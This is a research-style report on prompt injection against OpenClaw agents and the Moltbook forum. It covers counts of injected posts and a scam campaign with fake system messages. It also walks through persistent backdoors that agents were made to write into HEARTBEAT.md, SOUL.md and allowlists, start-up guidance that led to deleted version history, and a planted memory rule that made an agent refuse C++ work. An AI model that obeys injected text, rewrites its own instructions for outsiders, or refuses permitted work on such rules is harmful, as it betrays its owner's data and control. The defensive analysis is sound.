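Even so, not every jump in activity came from the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute a surge of comments between 4 and 6 February to a change in the instructions. But in *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traces 118,199 comments on 5 February to four accounts, which posted with the timing of automated scripts.

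### The open database

By 31 January, the researchers Jamieson O'Reilly and Gal Nagli had separately found that strangers could get into Moltbook's database. O'Reilly had found the exposed OpenClaw gateways a week earlier. 404 Media reported his Moltbook discovery and, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, verified it independently. Nagli's employer, the cloud-security company Wiz, gives the fullest account in *Hacking Moltbook*.

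Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service that gives each site a key. The key can safely appear in the code of the site's web pages if the site also sets rules for which records a visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had not set them. Nagli found the key within minutes of browsing the site, and it gave him access to the whole database.

He could read the account keys of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. Anyone with an agent's account key could post and send messages in its name. This gave them control of the agent's Moltbook account, though 404 Media described it as taking control of the agent. An intruder with the key to Ana's agent could not run commands on her laptop unless the agent also read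 a planted instruction and obeyed it.

Nagli could also change existing posts, and he edited one to prove it. This was more serious for prompt injection than the leaked addresses, because an edited post keeps its rank, its author's name and its approving comments, while a new post from an unknown account starts with no votes and few readers. An attacker could have rewritten the most popular post on the site, and every agent that opened it at its next check would have read the new text with no sign that anyone had changed it. Wiz reports no access to heartbeat.md, which would have been worse.

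Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 Moltbook had secured the tables that held the account keys and owners' details, but anyone could still edit posts. Nagli noticed this at 00:31, and Moltbook blocked the edits 13 minutes later. By 01:00 it had secured the remaining tables. Anyone who had already copied a key could still have used it, so Moltbook also cancelled all the keys. According to Li, the site was offline for about 44 hours, and when it came back on 3 February every agent had to authenticate again.

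Wiz does not report that anyone exploited the vulnerability before the fix. But it points out that the exposure raises doubts about the posts, votes and scores from those days, and most studies of Moltbook rely on that data.

### Four counts

Riegler and Gautam (2026) covered Moltbook's first 72 hours in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, written for the Norwegian research institute Simula. They counted 506 prompt injection attacks aimed at agents that read the posts, equal to about 2.6 per cent of the posts in their sample. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the report gives examples that pushed agents to upvote posts, follow accounts or make API calls.

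Riegler and Gautam published their data as an archive and kept adding to it. Two of the other studies use data from it, so their samples overlap.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked more broadly for language that might prompt another agent to do something. They flagged every post that contained at least one word or phrase from their list, which included "use", "run", "should" and "how to". A post that advised agents to use shorter summaries would count. They flagged 7,173 of 39,026 posts, or 18.4 per cent, which is surprisingly low given how common the listed words are.

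Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days for patterns typical of seven kinds of attack. Their detector flagged 15,915 items. What they call API injection made up 61.5 per cent of these, social engineering 31.9 per cent, and prompt injection 3.7 per cent, or about 590 items. Much of the social engineering consisted of essays urging agents to free themselves from human rules.

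In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model instead of a word list to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. The classifier first separated out harmless posts, then sorted the rest as toxic, manipulative or malicious. It labelled 3,378 posts (1.48 per cent) malicious, and a security specialist reviewed these by hand. 10a Labs then grouped them by meaning into 74 classes. Some posts tried to collect account keys or persuade agents to install untrusted skills. Others offered free access to a language model through a server that could have recorded everything the agent sent, or gave setup steps that would have run a stranger's code on the owner's computer.

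| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 2,812 comments | Sentiment, behaviour and network analysis | 506 prompt injection attacks |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts, 5,712 comments | Word list | 7,173 posts (18.4%) with action-inducing language |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | Pattern matching | 15,915 attacks, 3.7% of them prompt injection |
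| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model, with some manual review | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%) |

10a Labs also reports that 18.28 per cent of posts were harmful in some way. Most of these were posts it classed as manipulative, a category it warns is probably too broad. The similarity to Manik and Wang's 18.4 per cent is a coincidence, since their figure covers advice of any sort, most of it presumably harmless.

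### Two campaigns by one operator

A few people could change these totals a lot. On 31 January, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman ran two spam campaigns, and 10a Labs thinks a single operator was probably behind both. The first produced 5,295 posts calling on agents to trade votes, 4,999 of them within one minute. The second produced 1,884 posts with a cheerful greeting as the title. These posts contained a prompt injection disguised as a system message, with fake calls that would make an agent reading them upvote and follow.

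The second campaign alone had more than three times as many posts as the total number of injections Riegler and Gautam found in their sample. It began late in the afternoon on the last day they covered, so they may have caught only part of it. They too named TheHackerMan among the most prolific manipulators. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that somebody had instructed the agents to behave this way and that they did not come up with it themselves.

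The malicious posts in 10a Labs's study were similarly concentrated in a few accounts. The largest class, a trading-signal scam, came from two accounts, and so did the second largest. The number of posts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and the rate of malicious posts on a given day may depend on whether one person is running a script.

### What a count can show

A word list only shows whether certain words appeared, so it can't distinguish an attack from a warning about one, and Moltbook had many warnings. Among posts with more than 50 comments, 10a Labs found that the third-largest topic was supply-chain security, including the malicious skills on ClawHub. If an agent warns others by quoting a planted instruction, its post will match the same pattern as the attacker's. A word list also misses attackers who phrase the request differently.

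Zhang, Mei and colleagues' results show that the number of prompt injections found depends heavily on the list. Their attack detector found about 590. A separate scan of the same posts and comments, for leaks and other security problems, found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Most readers would call those prompt injections too, so the paper supports two counts that differ by a factor of almost nine. The paper's main example of a prompt injection is a post with code for exploiting a flaw in Moltbook's voting system. This is an attack tutorial, which an agent would not mistake for a request from its owner.

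10a Labs used a language model, which can take context into account, so its count is the most credible of the four for malicious posts in general. But it isn't a count of prompt injections, because the malicious category includes ordinary scams, and the second-largest class is false predictions that civilisation will collapse.

Votes are no better a measure of how well an attack worked. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attack posts averaged 309.3 points, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, and concluded that the site's ranking rewarded attacks. But the four highest-scoring posts, all of which they class as social engineering, together had about 2.77 million points. Even if all 15,915 flagged items had been posts with the reported average, these four would account for 56 per cent of the points. Three of them came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, which are among the four accounts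 that Li identified as a scripted comment farm. The scores probably reflect somebody's ability to manufacture votes more than what appeals to language models.

### Whether agents read and obeyed the posts

The counts show that people or agents posted prompt injections on Moltbook, but they provide little evidence about whether agents read the posts and no evidence about what happened on an owner's computer afterwards. Manik and Wang write that they could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction, and 10a Labs did not try to measure compromise.

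Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 7.5 per cent of replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9 per cent as compliant, while 17.0 per cent discussed the post as philosophy. Manik and Wang found that posts with action-inducing language drew a larger share of warnings and slightly less endorsement than other posts. They interpret this as a sign that agents police one another.

Their evidence for that is weak. They had 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, and they also sorted the comments by keyword. If one agent posts that nobody should run a certain skill and another agrees that the skill is unsafe, the post counts as action-inducing and the reply counts as enforcement of a norm, although the two agents agree. Replies also don't show whether an agent complied, because it can write that it has followed an instruction without doing so, or follow it without replying.

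Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe one post that came closer to a real test. The account that posted it asked agents to reply with a code word and hid this instruction in text that a web browser would not display. A reply with the code word would have shown that an agent had read the hidden instruction and obeyed it. The researchers don't report how many agents answered.

Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of the security company Zenity ran the best field test. In several submolts, they published posts linking to a website they controlled, which recorded each visit and did nothing else. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports visits from more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints in over 70 countries in under a week. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* gives a total of more than 1,600 visits and places the largest group of endpoints, 468, in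 the United States. Another Zenity page gives lower figures, more than 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, possibly from an earlier stage of the test.

Cohen and Donato also tested different kinds of posts in a laboratory, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus as backend models. The models mostly ignored simple prompt injections. Posts that told a story and read like ordinary forum contributions worked much better.

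The field test is good evidence that many agents read strangers' posts and acted on them without their owners' involvement. It is weaker evidence that the agents mistook the posts for orders from their owners, because forum readers normally follow links in posts that interest them. A harmless visit also doesn't show whether the same agent would have handed over a password. Some visits may have come from people or ordinary web crawlers, although Zenity attributes them to agents on their heartbeat. The reports also don't give the number of agents that saw the posts and ignored them, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate.

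The visits would still have been useful to an attacker. An agent that opens the attacker's link loads the whole page into its context window. The attacker controls everything on that page and can change it at any time, and the content never passes through Moltbook's own filters.

Cohen and Donato also noticed other agents posting variations of the pair's content. An injection might have spread from one agent to another, but Cohen and Donato give no count, and scripted accounts also copy popular posts. Researchers measured this kind of spread properly only later, in simulated chat channels.

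Attackers posted prompt injections on Moltbook, and agents almost certainly read some of them, since hundreds of agents visited links in the same feed. None of these studies documents an agent that obeyed an injection on Moltbook and harmed its owner. Such harm would be hard for the researchers to see, because it would occur in the owner's files and accounts, and they could observe only the forum.

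### Who wrote the posts

Many critics objected that Moltbook was not a society of agents. The database showed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script, or publish a post themselves with a simple web request. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. For Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher joined the site posing as a bot and found mostly spam and scams.

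Li tried to measure the human share from the rhythm of posting. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat should do so at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation of the intervals between an account's posts,

CoV = *s* / *m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the intervals and *m* is their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a CoV above 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were in between.

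Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a lobster religion and manifestos against humanity. None started with a clearly autonomous account.

The percentages are less solid than they look, because an agent on a heartbeat doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose it decides independently at each check and posts with probability *q*. The number of checks between posts then follows a geometric distribution, and the coefficient of variation is

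CoV = √(1 − *q*)

An agent that posts at one in five of its checks has a CoV of 0.89, so Li's method would not class it as autonomous even if its owner never touched it. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to get below 0.5. If its owner also closes the laptop at night, the value could rise above 1. The method can also wrongly class a person's script as autonomous if the script posts every ten minutes.

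Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown in early February, but the paper contradicts itself about who returned first afterward. In one version, human-operated accounts returned first because somebody had to enter a new key. In the other, agents on a heartbeat returned first because they needed no manual work. The first version makes more sense, since Moltbook had cancelled every key, but the contradiction weakens the check.

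Other evidence does support the broad conclusion that people were closely involved. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during working hours in North America and Europe, although software can post at any hour. They also found that 51.2 per cent of comments were exact copies of a template.

10a Labs argues that who wrote a prompt injection makes little difference to how dangerous it is, and it is right about the attacks. Most injections start with a human attacker anyway, and a backend model receives the same words whether a person or another model wrote them.

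Whether an account is run by an agent, a person or a script matters much more for reading posts than for writing them. A script that only posts has no model to deceive and no private files to lose, so a network of 1.5 million accounts may contain only thousands of vulnerable agents. Zenity's 1,000 endpoints are a better indication of the scale than the total on the home page. If people or scripts wrote many of the replies, the studies of replies are also weaker evidence of how language models react to an attack. The defensive comments could have come from agents that recognised the danger, from their owners, or from a template.

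### The check for humans and the sale to Meta

In early February, after the two spam campaigns, Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep people out. Before a post appears, the account has to solve an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. 10a Labs notes that people could get past the test by giving the puzzle to a language model and publishing the post with a script. The test also does nothing to prevent prompt injection, because an attacker's agent can solve it as easily as any other agent.

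Moltbook had more success against the comment farm. Li found that the share of comments from the farm's four accounts fell from 32.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In early June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, about 7 per cent, had a verified human owner.

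The sale also transferred the instruction file. Nine days later, Snyk audited a copy of the Moltbook skill on another marketplace and rated it a medium risk. The skill still had agents act on public posts and follow instruction files fetched from a remote server. Owners who had connected their agents in January had trusted Schlicht with those files, but a company they had not chosen could now edit them.

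## February and March 2026: reporting, scanning and restrictions

When the ClawHavoc uploads began, ClawHub had no malware scanning and almost no rules about who could publish. In February OpenClaw's developers added user reporting, then an outside malware scan, then a scanner of their own. They also recruited a security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, who had planted a test skill on ClawHub in January.

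### Reports from users

The first measure was a reporting feature, which The Hacker News described in its coverage of Koi's audit at the start of February. Any signed-in user can report a skill and can have up to 20 active reports at a time. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. Moderators can then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher.

Four users can therefore hide a dangerous listing without waiting for a maintainer, but they can also hide a competitor's honest skill, which is presumably one reason for the cap on reports per user. The cap makes reports a poor tool against bulk uploads. One ClawHavoc account had 354 skills, and hiding them all this way would have taken 354 × 4 = 1,416 reports, the full allowance of 71 users. ClawHub deleted the account instead. Its later moderation rules, published by OpenClaw, also let it place a publisher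 on hold, so that new uploads may be hidden until someone reviews the case.

Reports also depend on someone noticing the harm, which the victim of an infostealer may not do.

### The VirusTotal scan, step by step

According to HEAL Security (2026), on 7 February OpenClaw released a version with a code safety scanner for skills and plugins, and announced a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's threat intelligence service. From then on, ClawHub put every published skill through the same process, which OpenClaw described in its announcement.

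Suppose Ben, Ana's neighbour, publishes a skill called Garden Diary. ClawHub packs the skill's folder into a ZIP archive and adds a file with the publisher's details and the version history. It always uses the same compression and timestamps, so identical contents produce an identical archive. It then computes a hash of the archive, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the files changes.

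ClawHub looks up the archive's fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that exact archive, it returns the verdict immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan. The lookup alone is a weak defence against copies because the archive includes the publisher's details, so the same malicious folder published from a second account has a new fingerprint. The new scan is more likely to detect a copy because antivirus programs examine the files inside the archive. According to Vincent Koc and colleagues in *ClawHub Security Signals*, VirusTotal consults around seventy antivirus engines and reputation services.

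VirusTotal's Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini language model, then reads the skill, starting with SKILL.md and continuing with any scripts and resources that file refers to. It summarises what the package does, noting whether it downloads and runs outside code, opens sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could lead an agent to act unsafely.

ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It shows the result on the skill's page with a link to the full report. It also rescans all active skills daily, which can catch malware that VirusTotal did not recognise at first. The initial scan runs in the background after Ben publishes, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Ana could install Garden Diary before the verdict arrives.

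OpenClaw expected false alarms and invited publishers to appeal. Around the end of April, Steinberger wrote in an OpenClaw post that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The check therefore often flagged legitimate skills, but its error rate can't be calculated from these appeals, because they exclude authors who never appealed and don't show how many warnings were correct.

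### What a scan can tell about a gardening skill

Ben's SKILL.md contains two instructions. Every Sunday, the agent should email the owner's garden notes to the secretary of the gardening club. It should also fetch the week's planting list from the club's website and follow it.

A file containing Atomic Stealer, the Mac malware in ClawHavoc, is harmful on anyone's computer, and an antivirus program can recognise it by comparing it with earlier samples. The wording of the instruction about the email doesn't show whether it is harmful, because that depends on what the user wants. A club member who installed Garden Diary to share her notes wants the agent to send them. If Ana installed it to keep track of her tomatoes, and her notes mention when the house will be empty, the same instruction causes a leak.

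For this reason, Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose relates to the authority it requests and the setting the agent works in. A scanner can compare the purpose with the requested authority, but it has no access to Ana's notes. It also can't treat every instruction to send mail, run a command or use a password as an attack, because useful skills routinely do these things. There may not even be an attacker. OpenClaw gives the example of a well-meaning skill that directs an agent to a tool that can wipe a company's live systems if the agent chooses the wrong option.

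In the February announcement, OpenClaw conceded that a malicious instruction in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature". Code Insight looks for such instructions, and many early ClawHavoc skills stated their harmful command openly, so The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* goes too far in concluding that the software cannot catch prompt injections. However, the announcement gives no detection rate, so readers cannot judge from it how often Code Insight succeeds.

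The planting list creates a separate problem because it can change after ClawHub approves the skill. On the day of the scan, the list recommends beans. A week later the club changes it to carrots, and Ana's agent puts carrots in her calendar. Garden Diary's own files have not changed, so the daily scan finds the same fingerprint and the same contents. Whoever controls the website could replace the list with an instruction unrelated to gardening. Moltbook's heartbeat file gave its owner the same power over subscribed agents. The ClawHavoc skills had already exploited this gap by storing their malware outside the package.

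A scanner can warn that a skill fetches outside material, but legitimate weather and news skills do that too. In June, VirusTotal (2026) offered a partial remedy, a plugin that scans files as they appear in the folders an agent uses. It can quarantine a known malicious program after the download. To avoid uploading private prompts, however, the plugin by default checks only the fingerprints of instruction files such as SKILL.md, and a file with newly written instructions would have no match.

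### ClawScan

By 25 February, ClawHub was also publishing verdicts from its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 says ClawHub added both scans because of the malware researchers had found earlier that month. In June, OpenClaw described the first version of ClawScan as an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and prompted to look for the agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OpenClaw says the scanner caught real attackers but doesn't say how many.

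ClawScan looks for differences between what a skill's publisher declares and what the skill needs. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows the result for a skill that checks OpenClaw installations for security problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classified the skill as benign with medium confidence. The skill required an account key and uploaded file contents only when the user ordered a scan, which matched its description, but the review recommended checking a few privacy points before installing it.

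In another ClawHub review, ClawScan examined a skill that consisted only of instructions. It reported a lower risk at installation, because ClawHub wrote no program to the user's computer, but flagged that the steps could later fetch and run arbitrary code. It also flagged that the skill relied on other skills that needed account credentials, although its listing declared no credentials.

This approach handles part of the Garden Diary problem. If Ben's description leaves out the weekly email, ClawScan can flag the omission whatever his motives. If he declares the email, the description matches the behaviour, and the owner has to decide whether she wants it.

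Most doubtful cases are rated "suspicious", the middle category. On 31 May, in data from Koc and colleagues, ClawScan rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. Because the warning covers more than a third of the marketplace, users learn little from it about any one skill. The first ClawScan was also closed source, so it was hard for outsiders to check its ratings. An open version, ClawScan (2026), followed on 24 June.

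### O'Reilly's appointment

The announcement of 7 February named O'Reilly, who had exposed weaknesses in OpenClaw within the previous two weeks, as lead security adviser. OpenClaw's published security programme put him in charge of the threat model (a list of possible attacks and existing defences), the scope of a code review, and the process for handling vulnerability reports.

The programme was planned to last about 12 weeks. The developers intended to start the threat model in public in the first two weeks, then publish a list of security goals, and then review all the code by hand. They aimed to fix critical flaws within seven days. Their goals included integrity checks for ClawHub skills and explicit approval for sensitive actions. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenClaw Trust* (2026) dates the public repository for the threat model to 6 February, so work had started before the announcement.

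O'Reilly wanted to go further than scanning. In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine, he argued for treating skills like mobile apps, with standardised security reviews, supply-chain checks and transparency requirements. He also said he still treated OpenClaw with caution. His website later described the role in the past tense.

The programme's page also conflicts with OpenClaw's security guidance from May on whether shell commands need the owner's approval by default. According to the programme's page, OpenClaw refuses commands outside the owner's allowlist unless she approves them. According to the guidance, OpenClaw intentionally runs commands on her machine without approval. The default may have changed between the two, or one of them may have been wrong. An owner who relied on the programme's page would expect a chance to stop a malicious skill's command, but under the May default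 she would not get one.

### Steinberger and his critics

Steinberger never presented OpenClaw as safe from prompt injection. When he announced the new name on 30 January, he wrote that prompt injection was "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" and advised people to use strong models. He also called security the project's top priority and listed 34 security-related code changes in that release. In the VirusTotal announcement a week later, he, O'Reilly and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero described the new measure as one layer of "defense in depth" and said more layers were coming.

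His critics see a fault that more scanning would not fix. The Hacker News traced the malicious skills to ClawHub's policy of letting almost anyone publish. VirusTotal (2026), OpenClaw's own partner, warned that without a sandbox the damage could extend to essentially the owner's whole system. A stranger can therefore write instructions that an unsandboxed agent can carry out with its owner's full permissions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls for building security into the architecture of OpenClaw and all other agents that use tools, instead of patching individual flaws.

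A related criticism is that OpenClaw would be vulnerable to prompt injection even without ClawHub. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* argues that language models cannot tell instructions from data and that nobody knows whether the problem is solvable. Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* calls prompt injection unfixable as long as agents have to process untrusted content to be useful. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in raising alarm, but OpenClaw's developers agree that the problem is unsolved.

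The critics have the better case on permissions. Scanning reduces the number of malicious skills that get through, but any that do can cause as much damage as before. It is less clear that open publishing is the underlying fault. Programmers have long used open package repositories such as npm and PyPI despite repeated malware, and a closed marketplace would not stop malicious instructions in emails and web pages.

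Steinberger later argued, in his spring post, that critics exaggerate. Of 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, the project closed 746 as invalid and published 535, which is a lot of acknowledged flaws for less than four months. He also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. He wrote that the researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and left out the sandbox. His objection to the disabled guardrails is fair, but broad shell access and no sandbox were OpenClaw's own defaults in May.

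### China's limits on banks and state bodies

In early March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Parashuraman (2026), in an article with the same title.

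Some of the notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One person told Bloomberg that a ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. Several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed the software, so that someone could check it and possibly remove it.

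*China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. The word "bans" in the title is too broad, since the notices allowed use with prior approval.

The notices gave security as the reason. Bloomberg linked the security concern to OpenClaw's broad access to private data and its ability to communicate externally, which are two parts of Willison's trifecta. It did not mention the malicious skills on ClawHub. Bloomberg also suggested that Beijing feared losing control of an important technology, but this was its own interpretation, and its sources did not report that the notices gave this reason.

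The limits were not a national policy against OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax were offering their own versions with one-click installation, and local governments, including those in Shenzhen and Wuxi, were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. A bank that keeps OpenClaw off its computers prevents the agent from accessing its files, which scanning ClawHub cannot do, but it also gives up any benefit from using the agent.

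## February to April 2026: injected instructions that stay in an agent's files

From early February, researchers studied what happens when an agent saves an injected instruction to a file. An instruction that exists only in one conversation can spoil one task, but if the agent saves it in a file that OpenClaw loads automatically, it comes back in later sessions and can change what the agent writes to other people and their agents.

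### From a web page to a standing instruction

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a web page about street parties. The page includes advice to end every party list with a link to the site's own checklist. The agent writes the summary and saves a note in MEMORY.md that party lists end with this link. A week later, Ana starts a new session and OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md. She asks for a shopping list to send to the neighbours. The agent adds the link and posts the list in the group, where Ben's agent reads it.

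OpenClaw can label the sentence as untrusted when the agent reads it on the web page. Once the agent saves it to Ana's MEMORY.md, the model can't easily tell it from a preference she stated herself. MITRE found in February that OpenClaw stored web content, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

OpenClaw agents are designed to save information to files. According to the *AGENTS.md* template, the agent starts each session fresh and its files are its "continuity". By default, OpenClaw also distils useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md over time. A passing remark in the daily notes, which the agent seldom opens, can therefore end up in MEMORY.md, which loads automatically.

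Persistence also changes the arithmetic of spread. If an instruction lasts for *s* sessions and finds *n* new readers in each, the earlier formula for new carriers per carrier, *R* = *n* × *p*, becomes

*R* = *s* × *n* × *p*

If an instruction reaches five new readers per session and 4 per cent of them comply, it has an *R* of 0.2 when it disappears after one session, so it eventually stops spreading. If it stays for ten sessions, *R* is 2, or less in a small group that runs out of new readers.

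### Where an instruction can stay

An instruction can stay in a workspace file, in memory, in a schedule or in an installed skill.

| Place | Who can write there | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md | Owner, agent, programs the agent runs | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Owner, agent, programs the agent runs | Start of a private session |
| Daily notes | Owner, agent, programs the agent runs | When the agent searches them, or after some resets |
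| HEARTBEAT.md | Owner, agent, programs the agent runs | Each heartbeat, by default every 30 minutes |
| The operating system's scheduler | Owner, or the agent through shell commands | At the set time |
| Installed skill | Publisher, owner, agent | Description automatically, full text when the model opens it, start-up code at each start |

The rule that MEMORY.md loads only in the private session comes from OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, which describes a release later than 2026.9.7, so the behaviour in spring may have been different. Under this rule, an instruction in MEMORY.md can affect a group only through something the agent sends from a private session, as with Ana's list. AGENTS.md also loads when the agent replies in the group, so it is a better place for instructions meant to spread. The *AgentWorm* experiments used that file for their self-spreading instructions.

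### Two demonstrations in early February

On 3 February, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (2026) how a web page could give an attacker lasting control. In their test on OpenClaw itself, a user asked the agent to summarise a page the researchers had prepared. Text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's output, and the model ran a command that added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md without first asking the user.

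From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes and carried them out. One task sent the researchers the file that held the user's account keys. In a smaller test, an injection changed the agent's memory so that the agent wrote only in capital letters in every chat. The attacker needed no access to the user's accounts, only a page that the agent would read. McCauley and colleagues don't report the backend model or the number of attempts, so their test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

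McCauley and colleagues compare the design with a rule in operating systems that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both. The rule makes it harder for an attacker to rewrite a program while it runs. OpenClaw's agents can edit the instructions they will follow in the next session, and the researchers recommend that the user approve such changes. Approval works for AGENTS.md, which rarely needs to change, but less well for the agent's memory, because the agent has to write down what it learns.

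A second demonstration, Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, planted a backdoor through a document. Underhill (2026) reported it on 4 February in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*. In the demonstration, an employee has connected OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The agent processes a document that begins with ordinary business text and contains an injection further down. While doing the user's task, the agent also adds the attacker's Telegram bot as a new chat channel and puts the attacker's account on the allowlist.

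The attacker can then write to the agent as if he were its owner. The gateway still checks senders, but against a list the agent has just changed. In the demonstration, the attacker listed files on the user's desktop, copied their contents and deleted them.

He also had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes. In the new text, he told the agent to fetch further instructions from his server, so he kept his influence even after the user removed the Telegram channel. OpenClaw recommends that owners back up the workspace with Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Restoring a clean copy of SOUL.md would help after a simpler attack, but here the scheduled task would overwrite it within two minutes. The owner would have to find the task first, and it is outside the workspace.

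Zenity used a running OpenClaw installation and names GPT-5.2 as an example backend model. The attacker needed to control only the document. Zenity claims that a different model would not materially change the outcome, but it reports no trials with other models, and later experiments showed large differences between models.

### Guidance that loads with a skill

Normally only a skill's name and description load automatically. A skill can bypass this limit with a start-up hook, which is code that runs before the owner's first request and can add whole files to the model's instructions. Honest skills use hooks too. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found 134 popular skills on ClawHub that used them. The highest-rated one had 221,000 downloads.

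Liu and colleagues wrote skills whose start-up files contained bad advice in the style of professional guidelines. In one example, the guidance described the folders that hold a project's version history as temporary clutter. When the user later asked the agent to free some disk space, it deleted those folders, and the history was lost. The guidance changed what the agent understood by cleaning up, without ever ordering it to delete anything, and took effect only when the user made a vague request.

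Liu and colleagues tested OpenClaw 2026.3.12 with default settings, on a computer set up for a fictional developer with fake passwords and keys. The attacker had to persuade the owner to install a skill, but had no other access. They tried each of 26 skills on six backend models with two user requests, for a total of 312 runs.

The paper's abstract and introduction report different results. The abstract gives success rates from 16.0 to 64.2 per cent with 52 requests, while the introduction gives rates of up to 89 per cent with 78. The abstract's number of requests fits the experiment better, since two requests for each of 26 skills make 52. But neither 16.0 nor 64.2 per cent of 52 runs is a whole number, so these can't be plain success rates for single models. They may be averages over types of attack.

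The definition of success was also broad. Only ten of the skills were designed to make the agent take a harmful action, while eight were designed to make it give unsafe advice and eight to add advertising or similar content to its answers. Liu and colleagues also ran the requests without any planted guidance, but only on DeepSeek-V3. The rate was zero in three of six categories and 0.5 in the category for changes that give an attacker lasting access. They call 0.5 low, but if it is a success rate, half of the requests in that category counted as successful attacks even though no guidance had been planted.

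The experiment is good evidence that start-up guidance can change an agent's actions, but weak evidence of how often it does. Its ranking of the models is a little more useful, with DeepSeek-V3.2 the most vulnerable and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 resisting most categories of attack. Three scanners, two of them built by the researchers, each flagged at most one of the 26 skills.

### A skill the agent wrote itself

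An agent can also create a malicious skill on its own computer. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study in which an attacker's instruction led the agent to write a new weather skill whose description gave it priority over the real one. When the user later asked about the weather, the agent chose the new skill and returned the attacker's text.

The skill never passed through ClawHub, so neither VirusTotal nor ClawScan scanned it. When two skills have the same name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace instead of the one that came with the program.

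In another case, Deng and colleagues had the agent save a rule in MEMORY.md to refuse any request that mentioned C++. In a later session, the agent refused to write a simple C++ program. The rule is harmless, but a user who sees the refusal has little reason to suspect that a sentence from an old conversation caused it.

Deng and colleagues worked with a running OpenClaw installation. Their attacker had to send the agent an instruction it would accept. They don't say which model or version they used, or how many attempts they made. They propose checking each memory update before the agent saves it and keeping earlier copies to restore, but they don't report testing either measure.

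### Saving and acting measured separately

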